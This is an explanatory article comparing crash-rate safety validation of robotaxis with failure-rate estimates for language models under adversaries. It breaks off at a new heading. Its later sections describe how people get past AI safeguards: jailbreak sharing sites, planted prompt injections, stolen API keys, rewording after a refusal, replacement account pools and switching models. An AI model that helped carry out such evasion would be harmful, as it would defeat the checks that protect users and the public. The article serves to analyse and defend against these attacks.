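# Statistical safety validation with and without adversaries: automated vehicles and language models

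## How do crash statistics show that an automated vehicle is safe?

Statistical safety validation means using a record of a system's operation to estimate how often it fails, and working out how confident that estimate can be. Engineers have long applied it to aircraft and nuclear plants, and more recently to automated vehicles, meaning cars whose software does all the driving within a set area, with nobody at the wheel. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. Showing statistically that its cars are safe requires a count of their crashes, a count of the miles they have driven, and an estimate of how often human drivers crash on similar streets.

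Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can collect similar statistics by taking a large sample of ordinary use and counting how often the model does something harmful. Whether this count deserves the same trust as crash statistics depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook for vehicles because they seem natural there.

### What a clean record proves

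Suppose a car has a fixed probability p of a fatal crash in any given mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To turn this into a limit, find the value of p at which a clean run of n miles would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

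(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a limit of about 3 in 1,000. The 95% means that if the true probability were above the limit, a run of n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

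*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the formula would no longer apply if a single death occurred along the way.

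The zero-failure test is also poor at identifying a car that is safer than human drivers but not perfect. A car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only about a 9% chance of having none. To show that such a car is an improvement, a tester has to let deaths accumulate and compare their number with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

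Here the difficulty is random fluctuation. When rare events occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For 95% confidence, the gap between the expected human count and the car's count has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations. Writing H for the human rate per mile and V for the car's, the condition is n(H − V) = 1.645 × √(nV), and solving for n gives

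n = V × (1.645 / (H − V))²

With V 20% below H, this comes to about 5 billion miles, over which crashes involving the car would kill about 43 people, against an expected 54 for human drivers. But the car's actual count is about as likely to land above 43 as below it, so a car that truly is 20% better would pass only about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes 11 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles.

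Commoner events are much easier to study, as their results for three human benchmarks show.

| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher (95% confidence) | Miles to show a 20% improvement (95% confidence, 80% chance of passing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

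These figures are optimistic because they are based on a known, constant human rate, when the actual rate changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

Software engineers had met the same obstacle in aviation. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described it in 1993 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) restated the argument in defence of Kalra and Paddock. Littlewood and Strigini used the example of a requirement that an aircraft system have a probability of accident no higher than one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that from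 operation alone would take 3 billion hours without an accident, or over 300,000 years for one aircraft. Flying an aircraft before certification therefore adds almost nothing to whatever confidence its makers already had.

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian reasoning to ask how far a clean record should shift an assessor's existing belief about the failure rate. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a car drive t miles without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the assessor should put the chance of another t failure-free miles at one half. A clean record alone therefore supports confident predictions only over distances much shorter than the record. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as the quality of the design and the checks made during development. Strigini considers it more realistic to include such evidence, since nobody puts a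 car on the road knowing nothing about how it was built.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's cars have since driven a distance that looked out of reach in 2016, but in commercial service rather than in testing before release. In an announcement dated September 24, Waymo (2026) reported 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reported 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In its previous release, with data through March 2026, Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles and a 94% reduction.

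The city-by-city percentages imply that the 95% reduction is based on only 3 such crashes involving Waymo's cars, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo puts exact Poisson intervals around its crash rates. For a count of 3, the lower end of a 95% interval is the average at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 3 or more crashes, and the upper end is the average at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 3 or fewer. The interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even at the upper end, the reduction against 58 expected crashes is roughly 85%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The count could still rise a little, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

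These results don't contradict Kalra and Paddock, because serious-injury crashes are far more common than deaths, and a 95% reduction takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% reduction. Their conclusion still holds for deaths alone. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has too few miles to detect a difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. There is stronger evidence for more common outcomes. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% below the benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down 82%.

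Much of the work is in building the human benchmark. Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road in its comparison, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record has one entry for each of its vehicles in a crash, while a police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average. Counting crashes for humans and vehicles for the fleet would make the robotaxi look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for crashes that people never report to the police, which are 32% of injury crashes by a federal estimate.

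The remaining adjustment is for location. If a city's drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in its quiet district and 6 in its busy one, and do 80% of their driving in the quiet district, the city average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving in the busy district should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of streets. Waymo reweights the human rates this way, area by area. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

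An outside study shows that the choice of benchmark has a large effect on the result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 incidents to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40 for the ratio of the two rates.

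In San Francisco, though, the reduction was only 35%. The human injury-crash rate there is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study, but 6.71 in Waymo's current benchmark. The under-reporting correction explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains some of it too, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, without reweighting towards the streets where the cars drove. Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city is about 76% below the human rate in the IIHS data and 90% below it in Waymo's own. The reduction in injury crashes is therefore well established, but its exact size is much less certain.

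Some of the advantage also comes from cars driving empty, since a crash has fewer people to injure when nobody is in the car. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This seems to be good evidence that empty cars don't account for the whole effect, but it doesn't rule out that they account for some of it.

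The comparison is also with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, which is an easier standard to meet than a sober, attentive driver. It covers only one company, Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other operators must report their crashes but need not publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo for its mileage data.

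Waymo uses a safety case, not these statistics, to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument that draws on simulation, design analysis and tests against set criteria. Waymo then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked. This is close to the approach that follows from Littlewood and Strigini's argument, in which operating experience adds to a belief that rests on other evidence.

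### What the inference assumes

The step from a past crash rate to a claim about future safety depends on how the miles came about. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe driving as a sequence of concrete situations, each drawn at random from an operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations that a system meets in use. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x under that profile, and let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

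θ = Σ P(x) × f(x)

summed over all situations. Only f belongs to the car. A failure rate always describes a car together with a profile, and the same software can have a low rate under one profile and a high rate under another. Four assumptions allow an observed rate to stand in for the future one.

The tester must know the operational profile, at least well enough to say where the result applies. A great advantage of counting miles is that nobody has to write the profile down, because a car in ordinary traffic meets situations about as often as they occur. But the record covers only the profile that produced it. The five cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow, so its 271.3 million miles give almost no information about driving in snow. Testers who replace ordinary driving with chosen hard situations need an explicit profile to convert their results into a crash rate.

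The draws must be independent. If failures come in clusters, the miles contain less information than the same number of independent miles would. Suppose miles came in batches of ten that always went well or badly together, say because the same cars repeatedly pass the same awkward junction. Then 275 million failure-free miles would give only as much information as 27.5 million independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be ten times higher.

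Stationarity is the assumption that the operational profile stays the same between testing and later use. The car also has to stay the same, but in practice both change as cities build roads, companies move into new areas, and developers update the software. Waymo pools miles from many software versions because each version alone has too few. Zhao and colleagues treat a constant failure rate as a useful approximation and list the changing profile among the open problems. Strigini accepts that the assumption is normally false but defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails under constant conditions will not do better under changing ones.

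Waymo's results have been steady, which is somewhat reassuring. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles. At 271.3 million miles, after expansion to new cities and many software updates, it is 82% below. Changes in road traffic have apparently not undone the advantage so far.

Finally, the people around the car must not be choosing their actions to make it fail. This assumption usually goes unstated because the word "random" implies it. In the formula, P(x) does not depend on f(x), so how often a situation occurs has nothing to do with whether the software handles it badly. Other road users can be careless, drunk or aggressive without breaking this assumption, because their behaviour is part of the profile and the crash count includes its effects. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep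 crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A driver who runs a red light and hits a Waymo is dangerous, but has not studied the car's software to find out when it is least able to respond.

An attacker who had studied the vehicle and could produce the situations it handles badly would make P depend on f. A situation that had come up once in a billion miles could then come up every day. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their formulas have no term for an attacker.

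### The corresponding terms for language models

A language model takes in text and generates a reply one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it has computed. A query is one input to the model, including any documents or earlier conversation that come with it. Because the draws are random, the same query can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one another time. Failures of a language model are counted per query instead of per mile, and the operational profile is the distribution of queries that people and programs send.

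A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers that screen queries and replies, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might present a forbidden question as dialogue for a novel, or split it into parts that each look harmless.

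In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. The victim is the user, who may have asked only for a summary of the page.

Misuse is using a model to cause harm, with or without a jailbreak. A fraudster who asks a model to write a polite letter from a bank, then sends it to a thousand pensioners, has misused the model without defeating any safeguard.

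## Is road traffic really free of adversaries?

People study automated cars and act on what they learn. Some pedestrians and drivers push in front of a car they expect to give way, to save a few seconds. Protesters and vandals have blocked robotaxis, smashed their windows and set them on fire. Someone could also tamper with a car's sensors or software. How far this undermines a crash rate depends on what these people want, since a pedestrian in a hurry wants the car to stop, while a saboteur may want it to crash.

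### Playing chicken with a cautious car

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both lose far more. A pedestrian and a car heading for the same spot in the road are in a similar position. Going first is best for each, but waiting is better than colliding, and a collision would be much worse for the pedestrian.

Suppose that stepping out saves the pedestrian w seconds if the car yields, and that a collision would be as bad as losing C seconds. Let q be the chance that the car does not yield. Stepping out is worthwhile when

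(1 − q) × w > q × C

For small q, this means q must be below about w/C. If crossing now saves 10 seconds, and the pedestrian would give up a million seconds (about twelve days) to avoid a collision, the chance that the car fails to stop must be below 1 in 100,000. An unknown human driver may be drunk or looking at a phone, so most people wait.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball argued that automated cars remove this doubt. If a car always yields when it has room to brake, q is zero and stepping out is the better choice every time. He compared the passenger's experience to driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). In a summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he predicted that people in dense city centres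 would cross wherever they liked, slowing the cars so much that some trips would shift to walking and cycling.

The argument only works if pedestrians can recognise an automated car, a condition discussed in The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by their roof sensors. Other drivers can use the same knowledge. One passenger quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that a robotaxi "doesn't dare to compete for lanes", so other cars cut in front of it.

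Bolder road users do not necessarily cause more collisions. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist at a crossing who can tell an automated car from a human-driven one. When the car is automated, the cyclist always rides on and the car always stops. When the driver is human, the cyclist and driver each sometimes risk going, and occasionally both go at once. Across a million simulated crossings, collisions became rarer as the share of automated cars rose. This result depends heavily on the assumption that an automated car always stops. In a variant where the car had priority and cyclists paid a fine for crossing anyway, the cyclist's best choice was to wait.

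Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested how people behave in front of a physical vehicle. They used a version of the game called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing point in small steps. At each step, both choose at the same time whether to go slow or fast. Going slow takes more time, but if both arrive together, each receives a penalty, also measured in seconds. The best strategy is partly random. The chance of slowing down grows as the two get closer but never reaches 100%, because a player who was certain to yield would always lose.

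In the experiment, 27 pedestrians each made 20 crossings in front of a small one-person vehicle that followed this strategy. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could cut the motors by releasing a handle. The pedestrians had to take small steps, which slowed them in proportion. Of 5,773 data points, 572 involved a conflict, meaning that the pedestrian and vehicle would have collided if neither had changed speed. Between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, pedestrians yielded about as often as the model predicts. Closer than that, nearly all of them yielded, whereas the model predicts that about half would.

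The model fitted best with a collision penalty of only 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect the penalty for a real collision to be something like millions of seconds. The setting probably explains much of the gap. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, participants knew that someone could stop it, and the penalty also covers an uncomfortable near miss. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this doesn't reliably predict who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The experiment also had no vehicle that always yields, so it didn't test Millard-Ball's prediction directly. The three emergency stops are perhaps better evidence for it. Those participants said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person who could stop the vehicle, and would have been less aggressive without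 that protection.

A cautious car changes its own operational profile, P(x) in the formula θ = Σ P(x) × f(x), because people step out in front of it more often. They don't want to be hit, so they choose moments when they expect it to stop, and in most of those f(x) is 0. But if the car fails to stop for one in ten million people who step out, and people start stepping out three times as often, collisions of this kind triple even though the software hasn't changed.

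Habits like these spread gradually, so a running crash count would show the change. Waymo's steady advantage in injury crashes suggests that bolder pedestrians have not had a large effect so far, but a change in crashes involving pedestrians might not show in the total for all injury crashes.

Developers can also respond by making their cars less timid. Soni and Fox want vehicles to keep a small chance of not yielding, so that pedestrians can't count on them to stop. According to a March 2026 report by the local news site SFist, Waymo's cars drive somewhat more aggressively than they did when they first appeared in San Francisco. A more assertive car is harder to exploit, but miles driven by the earlier, more timid version are weaker evidence about the new version's safety.

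### Cones, fires and trapped passengers

In July 2023 a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel showed that a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would disable it. In a video, the group told people to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the bonnet, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. The campaign targeted Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors owned. The organisers complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and they timed their "Week of Cone" to come before state regulators voted on expanding both services. Cruise said the protest had little effect on its fleet.

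These protesters found a situation that the software handled badly, produced it on purpose and told others how to do the same. The vehicle method assumes that nobody does this. The failure they caused, however, was an empty, stationary car.

The attacks on Waymo cars in Los Angeles in June 2025 required no knowledge of the cars' software. During protests against federal immigration raids, people damaged at least six cars and burned some completely (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Passengers had already got out, and Waymo withdrew its cars from the downtown area. It is unclear whether the crowd singled out robotaxis, since people also vandalised electric scooters.

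Other attackers have relied on the car staying still when a person is close. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside, according to SFist's summary of a New York Times article. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and did not take control of it remotely. It drove off only when the man had moved far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another car and tried to open its doors. The passenger said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked.

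Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, described a more violent attack from May. Two people shattered the windscreen of an immobilised Waymo while its passenger was trapped in the front seat for about ten minutes. A human driver might have tried to get away. The car's caution around pedestrians protects them, but it also makes it hard for passengers to escape an attacker on foot.

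Crash statistics leave out almost all of this. American police forces and agencies share the definitions in the Association of Transportation Safety Information Professionals' *Manual on Classification of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2017). *Crash Events*, from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), explains that these definitions exclude anything that results from a deliberate act, such as suicide. Crashes caused by speeding or aggressive driving do count, so the total includes a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi and hits it by mistake, but not one who rams it on purpose.

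The police records behind Waymo's human benchmark generally follow these definitions. The empty cars burned in Los Angeles and the frightened passengers in San Francisco would not count in any case, because Waymo's comparison covers only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Leaving out such attacks is reasonable when comparing drivers, since a smashed window doesn't show how well a car drives. But a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi at night would need a separate figure for attacks.

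### Where vehicle standards put the attacker

Vehicle engineers treat hazards with and without an attacker as different problems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one standard for faults, such as a broken sensor, and another for cars that are in working order but still do something dangerous, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. The second standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by the car's user or by other people on the road. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

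ISO and the engineering association SAE International cover attacks on security vulnerabilities in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard assumes that attackers improve, and is meant to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods". It covers threat analysis, incident response and continuing risk assessment until the manufacturer ends security support for the vehicle. It describes risk using "attack feasibility", the ease of successfully carrying out the steps of an attack, rather than a frequency such as a crash rate. A long record without an attack does not make the attack any harder to carry out.

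The traffic cone does not fit neatly into this division. It gives nobody access to the car's computers, so it is hard to call it a cybersecurity attack. After 2023 it is certainly foreseeable, which suggests that ISO 21448 covers it, but it is also deliberate, which might make it feature abuse. ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision, so the boundary may change.

An intrusion into a fleet's software is clearly a security problem, and crash statistics are least useful there. Suppose an intruder took control of 3,000 robotaxis at once and made one in a hundred crash badly. That would cause 30 serious crashes in an afternoon, ten times as many as in Waymo's whole record of 271.3 million miles. The 3/n rule cannot exclude such an attack, because the crashes would not be independent. If nobody with the necessary skill tried to break in during those miles, the miles did not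 test the defences.

Robotaxis can fail together even without an attacker. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars caused gridlock because they could not get through junctions whose traffic lights had gone out. Barmann describes how many of them stalled again on July 4, 2026, in heavy traffic around the city's fireworks display. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that they had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. Both episodes were mainly traffic jams, but they show how a single condition can disable many cars that share the same software, so an attacker who could create such a condition would not need to tamper with each car individually.

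### Why attacks on the road stay rare and local

Crash rates have remained useful mainly because attacking cars in the street is slow, brings little reward, and requires the attacker to be there. Police in Denver suspect one man of throwing eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times after the service opened there in September 2026. He reportedly blocked cars with his Toyota and with traffic cones (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week at the time, so one person attacking cars this way could not reach enough of them to have much effect on the fleet-wide crash rate.

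Police also have pictures of him from the cars' cameras and have identified the car he was driving. In San Francisco, prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism in 2025 after four documented incidents. But identification is a limited deterrent. The Denver prosecutors' office said it did not believe the eggings were a crime because they had caused no damage, although Waymo says it has paid up to $2,000 for cleaning. San Francisco police classified the ten-minute attack in May only as "malicious mischief".

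An attacker in the street usually affects one automated vehicle, most often by making it stop. That can trap a passenger or block a road, but it is unlikely to cause a high-speed crash. Someone who wanted a serious collision would often have to put their own body or vehicle in the way. The rewards are also small, because a pedestrian saves a few seconds and a protester gets publicity, but neither gains much by repeating the act thousands of times.

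With remote access, one person could attack many cars without being near any of them, and would be harder to identify. A physical trick could also do serious damage if it made cars crash instead of stopping and was as easy to copy as the cone, which went from an activists' video to a widely shared prank within a week. People would have far more reason than a man throwing eggs to keep looking for weaknesses if they could make money from them, for example by collecting insurance payments for staged collisions or extorting a company by threatening its whole fleet.

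## Who attacks language models, and how do their inputs change over time?

Attacks on language models can pay well, and the attacker can work from anywhere. A technique that works in one conversation will often work in others, because every user of a model uses the same software. These conditions attract people whose aims, skills and patience vary widely.

### Who the attackers are

Hobbyists jailbreak models for fun, for status among other hobbyists, or to get content the model would otherwise refuse to write. They need only an ordinary account, and a failed attempt takes a few minutes. In 2023 many of them uploaded prompts to a website called JailbreakChat, where users voted for the ones that worked. The site collected universal jailbreaks with a blank space for any harmful request, so people could use them without knowing how they worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues,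 2025) reconstructed the site's rankings from archived copies.

Criminals and state groups use language models to get money, secrets or influence. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude while breaking into government email accounts and stealing technology from drone makers. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed their politics to suit paying clients. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) documents romance scams, fake legal services and covert influence campaigns by ChatGPT users.

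These groups often get access at someone else's expense. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model, with the cost billed to the key's owner. Criminals search apps and public code for keys that companies have left there by accident. A lone activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, according to Anthropic. A stolen key also hides the attacker, since the queries seem to come from its owner. Other attackers open accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers trying a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Others buy access, and black-market prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

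Some attackers are AI companies. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's replies without permission. Several wanted records of Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from users.

People can plant prompt injections without an account with the model. They only need somewhere to put text that an AI system might read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases, checked the matches, and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. The sites' own operators had written 81% of them. In a larger set of 15,387 injections, which included results from two other search services, people had used about 4,000 to protect their data from AI programs, 3,000 to expose bots, and 1,500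 to manipulate reputations. Planting an injection takes a line of text, but the person who plants it usually can't see what the model did with it.

Most people who plant instructions for language models are more a nuisance than a danger, but criminals do it too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system and so obtained the company's keys to models from several providers.

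Other attackers now delegate much of their work to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser. One criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large password-theft campaign in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous teams of agents.

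In most documented cases, attackers use the model running these agents as a tool to attack other computer systems. But the same methods could work against a model's safeguards. The Russian espionage group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software, then rewrote the software until they no longer did. Each further attempt takes only computing time, which someone else pays for if the key is stolen.

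### How a working attack spreads

An attacker begins by sending an input and reading the reply. In one case Anthropic described, an AI developer sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed. The developer then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

Anthropic doesn't report how many requests worked, but if one in 1,000 had, the test would have produced about 12 usable techniques. A random sample of queries from the test would then have shown a failure rate of about 0.1%. A sample from the later campaign could have shown a rate close to 100%, even though the model hadn't changed.

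Road users can't search for weaknesses this way. A pedestrian who wanted to know when a robotaxi fails to stop would have to keep stepping in front of it, and the first failure could kill them. Someone whose request is refused by a language model loses a few seconds, and can often tell from the refusal what to change. For example, a Russian propagandist working with a radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude score the staff's articles against criteria that included political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criterion, the propagandist gave it a neutral name and continued.

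Attackers then share what works. In 2023, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and reached dedicated websites 23 days later on average, according to *Do Anything Now* (2023). To avoid detection, members of one Discord community asked each other not to post their prompts publicly. Those prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Public collections can therefore miss jailbreaks for months while people are using them.

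The sharing has since become more professional. From late 2023, some websites offered jailbreaks and models together as a service. Criminals can now download free software that runs a whole cyberattack with AI agents. One operator of an influence campaign was preparing a course on the method.

The closest equivalent to a jailbreak for automated vehicles is the use of traffic cones to disable robotaxis, but anyone who copied this needed a cone and a nearby car. Copying a jailbreak takes almost no effort, and thousands of people can use it on the same day.

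Blocking an account doesn't stop its owner from using the same technique from another. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic also banned the developers of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where it is not available, but the developers were back within days. By contrast, the man suspected of egging Waymos in Denver was using his own car, which the police could identify.

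Attackers also switch models when one becomes too difficult. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The virology platform automated the switch by sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models.

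This displacement affects the failure rates of both models. If a developer strengthens the safeguards on model A and attackers move to model B, A's failure rate falls partly because it receives fewer hostile queries, while B's rises even though nobody has changed B. Drivers who cut in front of timid robotaxis also choose their targets, but only from the cars near them.

### How much of the traffic is hostile

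The companies' threat reports give no overall rate, so outsiders have to rely on public collections of conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six of these, with 2,224,629 conversations in total, and sorted them by automatic toxicity scores. The user's side scored as toxic in 110,229 conversations (5%), and both sides did in 36,288 (1.6%).

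Creo and colleagues treat these as attempted and successful jailbreaks, but the scores measure offensive language, not intent. Someone who swears at the chatbot can count as an attacker, while someone who politely asks for help with a cyberattack probably won't. The sample is also unusual, because two of the collections come from events at the hacker convention DEF CON and a third from a website that encouraged people to share their wildest conversations, although these three make up only 8% of the total. Careful criminals are probably under-represented, since they have good reason to avoid services that publish conversations. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of hostile use and could be too high or too low.

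The collection used by Piet and colleagues contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how common jailbreaks are.

The count by Khodayari and colleagues works out to about 8 pages with prompt injections per million. This is a lower bound because their search could miss disguised instructions, languages other than English, and sites that show the injection only to AI agents. The rate was generally lower on the most popular sites but higher on job listings and shopping sites, so an agent looking for work on someone's behalf would probably meet more injections than one reading the news. They also cite a Google analysis of a later period, which found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

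Investigators behind the threat reports can establish intent in particular cases, which the conversation datasets don't allow. But unlike the datasets, the reports don't show how much ordinary use there was, or how many cases the investigators missed. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March. It left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to study. In its September report, the company warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

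Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the ways the company finds suspicious activity: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Attackers who escape all of these aren't counted, so a rise in bans could mean more attackers or better detection. Investigators also have less evidence when customers use services that don't retain their conversations, as the virology platform did.

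Even complete records would not settle the question, because many hostile queries look ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. In two weeks, the studio sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude, and the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions resembled those of a normal role-playing app and that the deception could not be seen in any single exchange, so someone classifying the queries one at a time would have found almost nothing wrong. Hackers' queries often look ordinary too. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that hackers, like other users, most commonly use models for research and troubleshooting.

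The hostile share can also change quickly, because a few organisations can send much of the hostile traffic. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day. A ban could remove this traffic overnight, and new accounts could bring it back. Like a car's repeated trips past one awkward junction, queries from one campaign also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent queries.

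### How long jailbreaks last

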